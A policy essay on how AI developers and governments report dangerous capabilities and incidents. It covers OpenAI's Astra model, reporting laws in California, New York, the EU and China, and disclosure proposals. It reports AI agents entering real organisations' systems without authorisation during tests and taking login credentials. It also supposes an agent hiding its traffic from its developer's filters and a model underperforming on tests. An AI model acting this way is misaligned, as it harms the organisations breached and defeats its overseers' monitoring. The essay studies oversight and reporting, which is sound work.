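The two promises would work differently for a model with dangerous hacking skills. Anthropic's applies as soon as the model needs stronger protection, even if Anthropic has already added it. Google's applies only while the risk is "unmitigated", so if Google believes its safeguards work, it has nothing to report. That is a serious weakness, because officials would especially want to hear from an overconfident developer. Google also promises only to "aim" to share information, and only where this would help safety. Neither promise sets a deadline, and Anthropic's covers no government outside the United States.

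The institute found no framework for reporting serious incidents at any of the five American developers. OpenAI told the institute that it had internal response plans with escalation thresholds, but these determine who inside the company hears of a problem and are not a framework for reporting serious incidents.

OpenAI has promised more since then, mostly about break-ins. At the October hearing, Kwon said that it would notify the relevant parties immediately and update them regularly, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). The company has also set itself a timetable for publication. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* quotes an Australian ministerial aide who had read in the news in September that OpenAI would publish incidents that were "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those needing a minor investigation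 within 12. OpenAI decides when an incident is ready, so the timetable has the same weakness as a deadline that runs from confirmation.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra, its current flagship model, is the clearest public example of a capability crossing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which sets its risk thresholds, has a "Critical" level for hacking. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

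On the night of 6 August, after several days of tests, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out this level. It announced the finding the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after first telling a reporter, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It also paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. On 1 September, OpenAI formally placed Astra at the Critical level, its first model at that level. It began releasing the model on 3 September.

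Confirming the finding took up some of the 26 days between the provisional finding and the formal one. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100% on an existing test of its ability to attack known flaws. Staff worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so they built a new test from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Experts also tried the model on a well-protected browser and operating system, where it found unknown flaws and turned them into working attacks. Less than four weeks is not obviously slow for work of this kind.

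A reporting clock that started at confirmation would be too slow. With 15 days to report, OpenAI would have had until 16 September, 13 days after the release began. If the clock had started with the provisional finding, the report would have been due on 21 August, 13 days before the release. For capabilities, "cannot rule out" is therefore a better trigger than "has reached". OpenAI did act on the provisional finding, and it deserves credit for announcing that finding within a day.

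The date of the formal designation also affected OpenAI's promise to halt development at the Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards. The post that designated Astra as Critical also declared its safeguards sufficient for release, so OpenAI never officially considered Astra both Critical and inadequately safeguarded. The promise still had some effect in practice, since the company had delayed parts of the work and kept one large training run on hold until 28 August. But a developer that chooses when to declare a crossing can wait until it is ready to comply.

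What OpenAI told governments is much less clear. In the August post it promised to work with "relevant government agencies" to test Astra, without naming them. The September post doesn't mention governments. Neither post gives a date when OpenAI notified a government, so governments can only be assumed to have known from 7 August, when the news became public. Agencies that tested the model may have learned much more than a written notice would have told them. Everyone else had to rely on a blog post and the press, including an interview-style briefing on 1 September that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported.

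### The break-ins of 2026

Public accounts of the break-ins include cases involving OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The Google and Meta cases were connected with Irregular, an Israeli company that tests AI models for developers. Irregular also ran the tests in which Anthropic's models broke into three organisations.

| Case | Event | Discovery by developer | Notice to victim | Notice to government | Publication |
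|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19–20 July | 20 July | None mentioned in OpenAI's account of its response; Hugging Face told law enforcement by 16 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| OpenAI: Australian Medicare portal | 19 June (18 June in the US) | By 12 August | 10 September | 10 September, because the victim was a government agency | 24 September, by the prime minister |
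| Anthropic: three organisations | From April | 23–24 July | 27 July for two; third not yet reached on 30 July | None mentioned | 30 July |
| Google: three companies | May | Late July at the latest | Yes, date unclear | Yes, date unclear | 18 September, after a press report |
| Meta | Unclear | Late July at the latest | Unclear | Unclear | By 18 September |

The delays follow from these dates, with ranges where a company has given only a month.

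| Case | Event to discovery | Discovery to victim's notice | Victim's notice to publication | Step that caused most of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 8 days | 1 day | 1 day | Escalation of earlier alerts |
| Medicare portal | Up to 54 days | At least 29 days | 14 days | Detection, then the decision to notify |
| Anthropic | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | 3 days | 3 days | Detection |
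| Google | Up to 13 weeks | Unclear | Unclear | Detection, then the decision not to publish |

The Hugging Face case was the quickest, partly because the victim handled much of the detection and response. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reported that Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. The first officials notified were therefore told of an unknown attacker. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reconstructed what happened next from a talk OpenAI gave in August. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some login details that OpenAI's agents had taken. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because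 of the attack, and OpenAI realised that the attacker was its own model.

OpenAI told Hugging Face nine days after the break-in began, according to its own dates, so Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face* slightly overstates the delay. But counting from the first sighting in late May, the company had about eight weeks to stop the tests or warn someone.

**The Medicare portal.** An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a website that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's national health insurance. OpenAI found no sign that it had read patients' records. The company recorded the break-in internally by 12 August, during a review that it had begun after the Hugging Face incident, and then took at least another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. In the same month it had announced a provisional finding about Astra overnight. (Announcing a powerful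 new model is a good deal more comfortable than admitting to a break-in.)

Waiting for the facts left the flaw in the website open to anyone else who found it. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, took the portal offline on 15 September, 88 days after the break-in. Kwon agreed at the hearing that the agency might never have discovered the break-in without OpenAI's email. The agency did not need a finished investigation, because its own staff had to confirm the flaw anyway, and they did so within five days.

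OpenAI also sent its notice to the wrong place. It emailed an address for cybersecurity tips from the public at 2.42 in the morning, and nobody at Services Australia saw the message for almost 36 hours. The company had better contacts. In August 2025, an OpenAI employee gave officials four days' confidential notice that the company would announce an Australian office, according to emails that Australia's industry department released under freedom-of-information law (DISR, 2026). News of the break-in did not reach the prime minister's office until 19 September, nine days after OpenAI's email, though the government's own procedures caused that part of the delay.

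Anthropic says in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it began its search on a Thursday, had found all three break-ins by Friday, and on Monday notified the two victims it could reach. Neither had noticed anything. Nearly all the delay came before the search, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular had checked the logs closely enough while the tests were running. Anthropic started the review two days after OpenAI's announcement and in response to it, although it describes the review as proactive, in contrast to OpenAI's case.

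Google confirmed its case only after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. The company said it had not needed to announce the case because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). By Google's account, its Gemini model stopped each time it detected that it had reached a real company. But the model had already entered three companies' systems without permission, so each case was still an incident.

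Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* reported that Google told the victims, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reported a spokesperson's statement that it had notified the authorities. Google has not made clear when it did so. If it was in July, the people who most needed to know heard fairly soon and the lack of an announcement matters less, but if it was in September, press coverage prompted it. Meta said that its own model had neither escaped a secure test nor carried out an advanced attack, but the press accounts give no dates for calculating a delay.

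Several of these discoveries probably depended on one another. OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its logs. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it informed all the affected developers, including Google, in late July. If Google first learned of its case this way, it was because a competitor had published an incident and a shared contractor had passed on the warning. No rule required either company to do this for Google's benefit, and a developer that used a different testing firm would not have received the warning.

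The two tables cover only a small part of what has happened. OpenAI told the Australian inquiry that it had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and Anthropic has since reported a fourth break-in. OpenAI is still reviewing tests dating back to November 2025, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. Any break-in this review finds now will have gone unreported for longer than most of those in the tables. A smaller developer may not be able to afford such a review.

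## Legal duties to report to a national authority

California and the EU already had laws on reporting AI incidents when the 2026 break-ins happened. California's requirements mostly did not apply because the break-ins injured nobody. The EU's may have applied, depending on how serious a break-in has to be to be reportable. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a similar Illinois law takes effect at about the same time. China has separate rules that deal mainly with cybersecurity and unlawful content.

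The table's California entries follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and its New York entries follow the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before the Act took effect. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, lists the deadlines in the EU's Code of Practice. The Code is a voluntary document that explains how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the AI Act.

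| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Article 52 | EU Article 55 and the Code | EU Article 73 | China's incident reporting measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start** | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 | December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system | November 2025 |
| **Who reports** | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations | The same, if the model has a link to New York | Developers of general-purpose models trained with over 10²⁵ operations | The same developers | Providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software | Operators of networks in China |
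| **Trigger** | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | A serious incident | A serious incident | An incident rated "relatively major" or worse |
| **Clock** | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk | Two weeks | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | 2, 10 or 15 days | 1 to 4 hours |
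| **Recipient** | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | European Commission | The Commission's AI Office, and national authorities as appropriate | Market surveillance authority of the member state | For most companies, the provincial cyberspace office |
| **Content** | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, any link to internal use | The same | Evidence that the model meets the threshold | Chain of events, root cause, corrective measures | Initial report, then an investigation and risk assessment | Systems affected, damage, response, suspected cause |
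| **Confidentiality** | Exempt from public records requests | The same | Public list of models, with trade secrets protected | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets | Officials must protect trade secrets and personal data |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The same as Article 52 | Set by each member state | 10 million yuan in the gravest cases |

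### California

SB 53 applies to any *frontier developer*, defined as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations (individual calculations). A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents, but the attorney general can seek a penalty only from a large one, so a start-up with little revenue cannot be fined for failing to report. New York copied this arrangement.

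Three of the four reportable incidents need actual harm, and the fourth is a model's deception of its developer. The 24-hour deadline looks like an early-warning rule, since it covers an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But it applies only to something that already counts as a critical safety incident. Suppose a thief steals a model and announces a plan to attack a hospital with it. Under the Act the theft doesn't become an incident until it injures someone, so the 24-hour rule doesn't apply either. (The developer would presumably call the police anyway.)

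The report can be very short. A developer has to give the date, explain why the event qualifies, describe it in a "short and plain statement" and state whether it involved internal use of the model. It need not name the model, say whether the danger is over or identify anyone else who may have the same weakness. It may amend the report when it learns more, but it doesn't have to. A short form makes sense for a first notice because a long one would delay it. But an official who wanted to warn others would have to ask the developer for the missing details, and the Act gives the office no express power to demand an answer.

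Besides reporting incidents, large developers in California must send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment of catastrophic risk" from using their own models internally. These summaries are the only regular reports under the Act that can describe a danger before anything has gone wrong, and they cover unreleased models. They are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses and communicates to the office. In New York, the state's office must agree to any other schedule.

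The weakness is that a summary can only cover assessments the developer has made. A company that tests a model for hacking skills before release may treat the result as part of its release decision and leave it out of a summary about internal use. That would be hard to defend if hundreds of its engineers were already using the model, but under the Act the company makes the first judgement about what to include.

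SB 53 can also turn a voluntary promise into a legal duty. Each large developer must publish a safety framework that describes its capability thresholds, and can be fined up to $1 million for failing to follow it. If the framework includes a promise to notify the government when a model passes a threshold, as Anthropic's policy did in 2025, breaking that promise violates the Act. A developer that makes no such promise has no duty to notify, because the Act requires developers to explain how they define and assess thresholds but not to report a crossing. A cautious lawyer might well advise developers to promise less.

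The Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that knew its model had crossed a cyber red line could decline to discuss the crossing, but would face liability if it announced that none of its models posed such a risk.

### New York, Illinois and Washington

New York uses California's definition of a critical safety incident but gives developers 72 hours to report one, rather than 15 days. The 72 hours start when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's 15 days start when the developer "discovers" the incident, a word that SB 53 does not define.

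Suppose staff see strong evidence on a Monday and confirm it on Friday. In New York, the report is due on Thursday if Monday's evidence was enough for a reasonable belief. The law gives two starting points for the deadline, joined by "or", but letting a developer choose the later one would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation.

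The New York reports go to a new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT). Large developers must register with it through an online portal, renew the registration every two years and name three people officials can contact. A developer that fails to register may have to pay $1,000 a day. The rule is modest, but OpenAI's email to a public tip line in Australia shows how much delay a missing contact can cause.

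New York's original trigger was broader. An earlier text published by the New York State Senate defined a safety incident as one of several listed events that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* lists the events:

- a model acting on its own in a way that no user had requested;
- unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- a critical failure of technical or organisational controls;
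- unauthorised use of the model.

None of these required an injury. The same version allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. The governor signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It aligned several key definitions with California's. Having a single definition for both states is of some help to companies that have three days to decide whether to report. But New York gave up a trigger that would have covered the theft of model weights as soon as the developer had evidence of the danger.

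DIGIT may be able to recover some of this without new legislation. The final Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements if they would "facilitate safety and transparency". It could, for example, propose that developers report within 72 hours any crossing of a threshold in their own frameworks. Developers might argue that the legislature had deliberately chosen a narrower trigger, and a court might agree. California has no obvious equivalent. Its Department of Technology must recommend updates to three definitions every year, but these concern the size of models and developers and do not include "critical safety incident".

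Illinois SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes SB 315's requirements as similar to California's, plus independent audits of safety compliance. Audits matter for reporting because an auditor may find a crossing that the developer overlooked or decided not to count. An earlier draft of California's law would have required annual outside audits, starting only in 2030 to give the auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 53*. The final law has no such requirement.

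An event that qualified in all three states could therefore require three filings about the same model. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states share confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

Federal law could displace many of these state requirements. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts (overrides) it or where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with a federal body. A defence contract with a secrecy clause might prevent a report to California, which could matter for the models that other governments worry about most. California and New York may also accept compliance with a federal reporting rule roughly as strict as their own, but a developer that chose this route would still have to send New York copies of its reports.

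New York was still preparing for the Act in late November 2026, which suggests that no federal law had overridden it by then. The attorney general announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the state was directing large developers to register by 1 January, the National Law Review reported.

### Three duties in the EU

The AI Act contains three reporting duties that are easy to confuse. Article 52 concerns the size of a model, and Article 55 concerns "serious incidents" involving very large general-purpose models. Both apply to the same companies. Article 73 also uses the term "serious incident", but it covers AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring or medicine.

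Article 52 of the EU AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a general-purpose model has capabilities great enough to pose a "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The developer must give notice within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission may designate a model as posing a systemic risk even if it has received no notice.

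The second starting point can make notice due much earlier. Suppose a company plans to train a model on 20,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second. Together they perform 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, so they need about 14 days to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ operations and about 145 days to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. If the company has booked the chips for five months, it knows before training starts that the model will pass the European threshold, and the Commission could receive notice then.

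Article 52 requires providers to report when a model reaches a threshold, even if no harm has occurred. Neither American statute does this. Staff can calculate the threshold figure from the training plan, so there is little to dispute, and a model can't avoid triggering the duty by deliberately underperforming on a test.

Computing power, however, is a poor measure of danger. Officials learn from an Article 52 notice that a large model is coming, but not whether it can break into a bank's computer systems. The threshold also becomes less informative as training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that once needed 10²⁵ operations would need only about 10²⁴ two years later, far below the threshold. Meanwhile, every leading model easily exceeds the threshold, so officials can't use the notice to distinguish a routine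 update from a breakthrough.

A legislature could keep the form of Article 52 but base the duty on what a model can do instead of the computing power used to train it. It might require notice within two weeks when a model completes three of the four self-copying tasks, or when the developer expects its next model to do so. Officials would then learn about the ability itself, but they would have to rely on the developer's tests, which can produce errors and false alarms. For claims about computing power, they can use chip orders and electricity bills as a partial check. Requiring notice of both computing power and test results is probably sensible.

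Article 52 also has a gap for models that stay inside a company. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that intends to keep its best model for its own engineers therefore has a better argument that it need not give notice during training than one that plans to sell its model in Europe, even though the internal model might be more dangerous.

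**Article 55** requires the same developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition refers to AI *systems*, while Article 55 applies to the *models* inside them, which leaves some doubt about when a model developer must report a fault in a customer's product.

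The Code of Practice replaces "undue delay" with fixed deadlines for the developers that sign it, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI:

- two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of model weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

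The deadlines are better understood as a ranking of how urgently officials need to act than of how serious the harm is. A failing power grid or a thief with a copy of a model can do more damage every day, while linking a death to something a chatbot wrote may take a while. This may explain why the deadline for reporting a death is twice as long as the deadline for reporting a stolen model.

After the first report, a signatory must send an update at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The reports must cover the root cause, the chain of events and any patterns the developer has noticed. California requires much less follow-up, since amending a report there is optional.

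The difference is greatest for theft. A Californian company that has signed the Code must tell the AI Office in Brussels within five days if someone steals the weights of its best model, even if nobody has yet been harmed. When there is no harm yet, it does not have to send an incident report to California's Office of Emergency Services. Meta has declined to sign the Code, so it has no fixed deadline in Europe either, but Article 55 still binds it, and it must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means.

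Article 73 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems, which include software for hiring and for some medical devices, to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority in the country where the incident happened. The provider must report once it has linked the system to the incident or has good reason to suspect a link, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. It must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could compromise the investigation.

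The EU has postponed its high-risk rules through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, July 2026). The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to systems built into regulated products such as medical devices. Until a system legally counts as high-risk, its provider has nothing to report under Article 73. Articles from 2024 and 2025 often give the old starting date for these duties, August 2026.

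### China

China's National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Management Measures, in force since 1 November 2025, set the shortest reporting deadlines. They apply to anyone who runs a network in China or provides services over one. An operator of critical infrastructure has one hour to report an incident rated "relatively major" or worse, a central government body has two, and most other operators, including AI companies, have four. An incident gets at least that rating if it exposes the personal data of more than a million people or causes direct losses of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

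The four-hour deadline is workable because an operator can report the basic facts before it knows the cause. It must then send a fuller account within 30 days of finishing its response to the incident. Officials may reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had taken reasonable precautions and reported on time, which amounts to a limited safe harbour. But the measures apply only to incidents that damage a network or its data, so they don't cover a dangerous result in a laboratory.

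AI companies in China have a second duty under the interim measures on generative AI, which took effect in August 2023. A provider that finds its service producing unlawful content must stop the output, correct the model and report to the authorities. It must also report people who use the service for illegal activities. The measures set no deadline in hours and do not cover models not offered to the public. The authorities can therefore learn of a forbidden use from these reports, but not of a new capability in an unreleased model.

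China's National Emergency Response Plan of 2025 includes AI safety among the risks that authorities should prepare for, alongside natural disasters and epidemics. The plan gives officials a reason to build monitoring and response systems for AI, but it organises the work of government and does not set out what developers must report or when. Officials therefore still depend on the other rules to learn of an incident.

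### Two events under each law

A hypothetical large American developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice. On Monday 11 January 2027, its staff learn from a test that an unreleased model, which hundreds of employees already use, can break into well-protected computer systems on its own, which crosses the company's cyber red line. The same day, they find that a different model, working as an agent, has entered a foreign government's statistics portal without permission. It took no personal data and injured nobody.

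| Law | The hacking test | The portal break-in |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No incident report, but possibly part of the next internal-use summary | None, unless the agent deceived its developer, in which case 26 January |
| New York RAISE Act | No incident report, but possibly part of the summary due on 30 April | None, unless the agent deceived its developer, in which case 14 January |
| Illinois SB 315 | Probably the same as California, if its definitions are as similar as its requirements | Probably the same as California |
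| EU Article 52 | No new notice, since the notice about computing power was probably due months earlier | None |
| EU Article 55 and the Code | No incident report, but a report on the model's risks is due by its release in Europe | 16 January, if the break-in counts as a serious breach |
| EU Article 73 | None | None |
| China, for a Chinese developer | None while the model is unreleased | No clear duty |

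No law in the table clearly requires the company to report the hacking test promptly. New York comes closest to setting a deadline, as DIGIT's parent department wants internal-use summaries within 30 days of the end of each quarter. A result from 11 January would reach officials by 30 April, 109 days later, and only if the company had assessed what the result meant for its internal use of the model. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every 120 days, it would nearly double in that time.

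Releasing the model would end the delay. California and New York require large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and the EU's Code requires a report to the AI Office. A company can therefore prolong the secrecy by keeping the model to itself. OpenAI announced its provisional finding about Astra almost four weeks before the release, which was probably earlier than any of these laws required.

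The portal break-in is harder to decide because of the rule on deception. If the agent only exploited a flaw in the website, it did not deceive its developer, and the company would owe no report in California or New York. An agent that disguised its internet traffic to get past the company's filters might well have deceived its developer, but the company would still have to decide whether the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

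That condition is the hardest to apply. Entering a statistics website does far less harm than what either law calls catastrophic. But the company could reasonably argue that the website doesn't matter and that an agent able to hide from its own developer might do far worse elsewhere. Two companies with identical logs could easily reach different conclusions, and the one that decided against reporting would probably never have to explain why.

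In Europe, whether a developer must report depends on whether the incident is "serious". The Code's example of a serious cybersecurity breach is the theft of a model's weights, which is much graver than an agent accessing a public agency's statistics. A developer could also argue that an incident in, say, Australia is not the AI Office's concern, but the model is sold in Europe and the same agent could enter a European portal the next day. Reporting within five days would be safer.

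New York's original definition would have covered the break-in better than any of these, because the agent acted on its own in a way no user had requested. The company would have had 72 hours to report the event if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The definition would have been less useful for the hacking test, because a test result is not obviously an "incident".

None of these laws requires the developer to tell the foreign government whose portal its agent entered. Every report goes to an authority in the jurisdiction that made the law. Other laws may require the *victim* to report. For example, the EU's data protection rules give an organisation 72 hours to notify its regulator of most breaches of personal data, but the 72 hours start only when the organisation learns of the breach. Services Australia learned of its breach from an email OpenAI sent 83 days after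 the agent entered the portal, and SB 53 did not require OpenAI to send it.

### Reports filed so far

Almost no public information shows how these duties work in practice. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a portal where developers can file incident reports and internal-use summaries, and the public can report incidents. The page lists no filings. Individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, so a journalist who requested them could expect a refusal.

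From 1 January 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about the incidents it has reviewed, which should provide the first official figures. New York must do the same from 2028. California's report does not have to cover the internal-use summaries, the filings most likely to mention a capability crossing.

A count of zero could mean that nothing dangerous had happened, that developers had missed or concealed incidents, or that events such as the 2026 break-ins fell outside the definition. The office could make the figure more informative by also publishing how many reports it received from the public and how many it rejected as not qualifying. Repeated reports of events that the law doesn't cover would give legislators some evidence of where the definition is too narrow.

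## What a government does with a report

The laws in California, New York and the EU each give developers an office to report to, but its staff can rarely reduce the danger themselves. If a model can help someone make a virus, the people able to act may work at a health department or at a company that sells synthetic DNA. The office has to find them quickly and tell them enough to act without spreading a dangerous method.

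### From receipt to closure

The government should first acknowledge the report by confirming that a person has read it and naming an official the developer can call. When OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare portal, nobody there saw the message for almost 36 hours. If the agency had promised a personal reply within an hour, OpenAI would have known before four in the morning to try another contact. An automatic reply would have made things worse, because OpenAI would have assumed someone was dealing with the problem.

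Officials then check the report. They can't repeat a complicated test in an afternoon, but they can ask how many attempts the model had, whether the developer has released it and who can already use it.

The answers help officials decide how urgent the case is. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) sorts software flaws by the response they need, using four categories: Track, Track*, Attend and Act. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) recommends a similar system for AI. It favors this over a score out of ten, because such scores tend to measure technical severity and give officials little help in deciding what to do. It also recommends attaching rough numbers to words like "high", which one official might take to mean ten expected deaths and another a thousand.

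For help with biological weapons, the four ratings might work like this:

| Rating | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Track | A new model does slightly better than the last one on a biology test | Record the result |
| Track* | The third small improvement in a row | Ask the developer for monthly results |
| Attend | An unreleased, well-guarded model passes the early-warning threshold | Bring in specialists the same day |
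| Act | The model is already public, or someone has stolen its weights | Alert senior officials at once |

The last two rows could describe the same model, with the only difference being who can use it. Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed worried that small increases could add up to a serious danger without any one of them setting off an alarm. The second row addresses that worry.

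The report's rating and subject determine where it goes next. The office should keep a record of everyone who receives the report and give each of them only what they need. It should also reply to the developer, even if it decides to do nothing, because a developer that hears nothing can't tell whether to hold back a release. When officials close the case, they should record whether the report was correct.

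### The coordinated disclosure proposal

O'Brien and colleagues drew up their plan after interviewing 66 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society. It concerns *dual-use capabilities*, meaning abilities that pose a serious risk to security or public safety but may also help defenders. The plan has three roles:

- **Finders** discover the capability. They may be the developer's own testers, outside evaluators, government staff or independent researchers.
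- **The coordinator** receives reports, checks and rates them, and passes the important ones on. It also arranges legal protection for the people who report.
- **Defenders** do something about the danger. They include government agencies and AI companies, but also cloud providers and companies that make DNA.

A finder sends the coordinator a standard form that identifies the model and describes the tests, their results and any safeguards. The form leaves out the model's design and training methods, which a thief could use to build a competitor. The coordinator then sends the report to a working group, led by one agency, that handles the kind of risk reported.

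| Risk | Proposed lead |
|---|---|
| Chemical weapons | Department of Homeland Security |
| Biological weapons | Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | National Nuclear Security Administration |
| Hacking | CISA |
| Deception and manipulation | CISA |
| A model acting on its own | The coordinator itself |

The last row is the weakest part of the plan. A report about the self-copying model would reach the coordinator and stay there, because no existing agency is responsible for dealing with such a model. But if a threat could kill hundreds of people or more, the case would go to the President and the National Security Council.

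O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports. Handling 1,000 looks optimistic. If each report took one person three days, 1,000 reports would take 3,000 working days, and 15 people work about 3,300 days a year in total. That leaves almost no time for training or setbacks. With 100 reports, the staff could spend a month of one person's time on each. The budget also doesn't cover the working groups, which would do most of the expensive work.

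### When there is no patch

O'Brien and colleagues' plan borrows from how security researchers report software flaws. A researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately, often through a coordinator. The maker writes a patch, and the researcher publishes the details once users have had time to install it. The plan keeps the private report, the coordinator and the head start for defenders.

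Unlike a dangerous AI capability, a software flaw belongs to one product, and its maker can usually fix it. A developer that finds a dangerous capability can add safeguards or withdraw the model, but it can't stop other developers from reaching the same capability. In one of the proposal's invented examples, a new AI tool designs viruses well enough to worry biosecurity researchers, and a much wider group of people could probably build something similar within 6 to 12 months. Waiting therefore doesn't make the details safe to publish, the way it does with a software flaw once everyone has patched it.

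The defence may also take longer to build than the warning allows. DNA companies generally screen orders by comparing them with known dangerous sequences, and the tool in the example can design proteins that do the same harm but have different sequences. The companies would need a new kind of screening, which scientists would have to invent first.

According to O'Brien and colleagues, defenders have time only while malicious actors either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it. If a developer publishes a model's weights before anyone has properly tested the model, it can never restrict access again, and defenders have time only until somebody notices the capability.

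The borrowing works much better for hacking. A model that can find unknown flaws can also find them for defenders, who can then patch them, possibly by the thousands. In the proposal's other example, government agencies and a developer use a new model to repair critical infrastructure. A year later, a hostile country attacks with a similar model and achieves very little. This is plausible, but it assumes that every hospital and water company installs the patches, and that the attacker's model finds nothing new.

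### One office or several

O'Brien and colleagues propose that a single office receive every report. A researcher who finds something alarming would know whom to tell, and developers would deal with one form and one set of contacts. The US already has such offices in other fields, such as the National Response Center, which takes reports of oil and chemical spills. Under the proposal, specialist agencies would still carry out the response.

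Developers could also report directly to those agencies. Biologists at HHS would probably recognise a serious result faster than a general AI office would, and cutting out the coordinator removes a step where a report can get stuck. But if one model crossed several thresholds at once, its developer would have to notify several agencies, each of which might see only part of the problem. A report about deception might not have an obvious recipient. O'Brien and colleagues would let developers contact agencies directly as well as through the coordinator. That seems right, as long as the coordinator always gets a copy.

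In *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, Hersman (2026), a former US defence official, argues for a secure "AI Threat Fusion Center" in which companies and intelligence agencies share information with each other. A developer may see a user asking suspicious questions about a pathogen without knowing that the user belongs to a weapons programme, while an intelligence agency may know about the programme but can't see the questions. Hersman would start with biology, where governments and companies have no established way of sharing such information, and would bar officials from punishing a company based on what it tells them.

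The fusion centre could not replace an ordinary reporting office. Hersman expects that few people in the private sector will get security clearances and that all of them will be US citizens, which excludes many AI researchers. A university scientist with a worrying result needs a way to report it that does not require a clearance. The best arrangement is probably an open office that receives all reports and a secure centre that assesses the few involving weapons.

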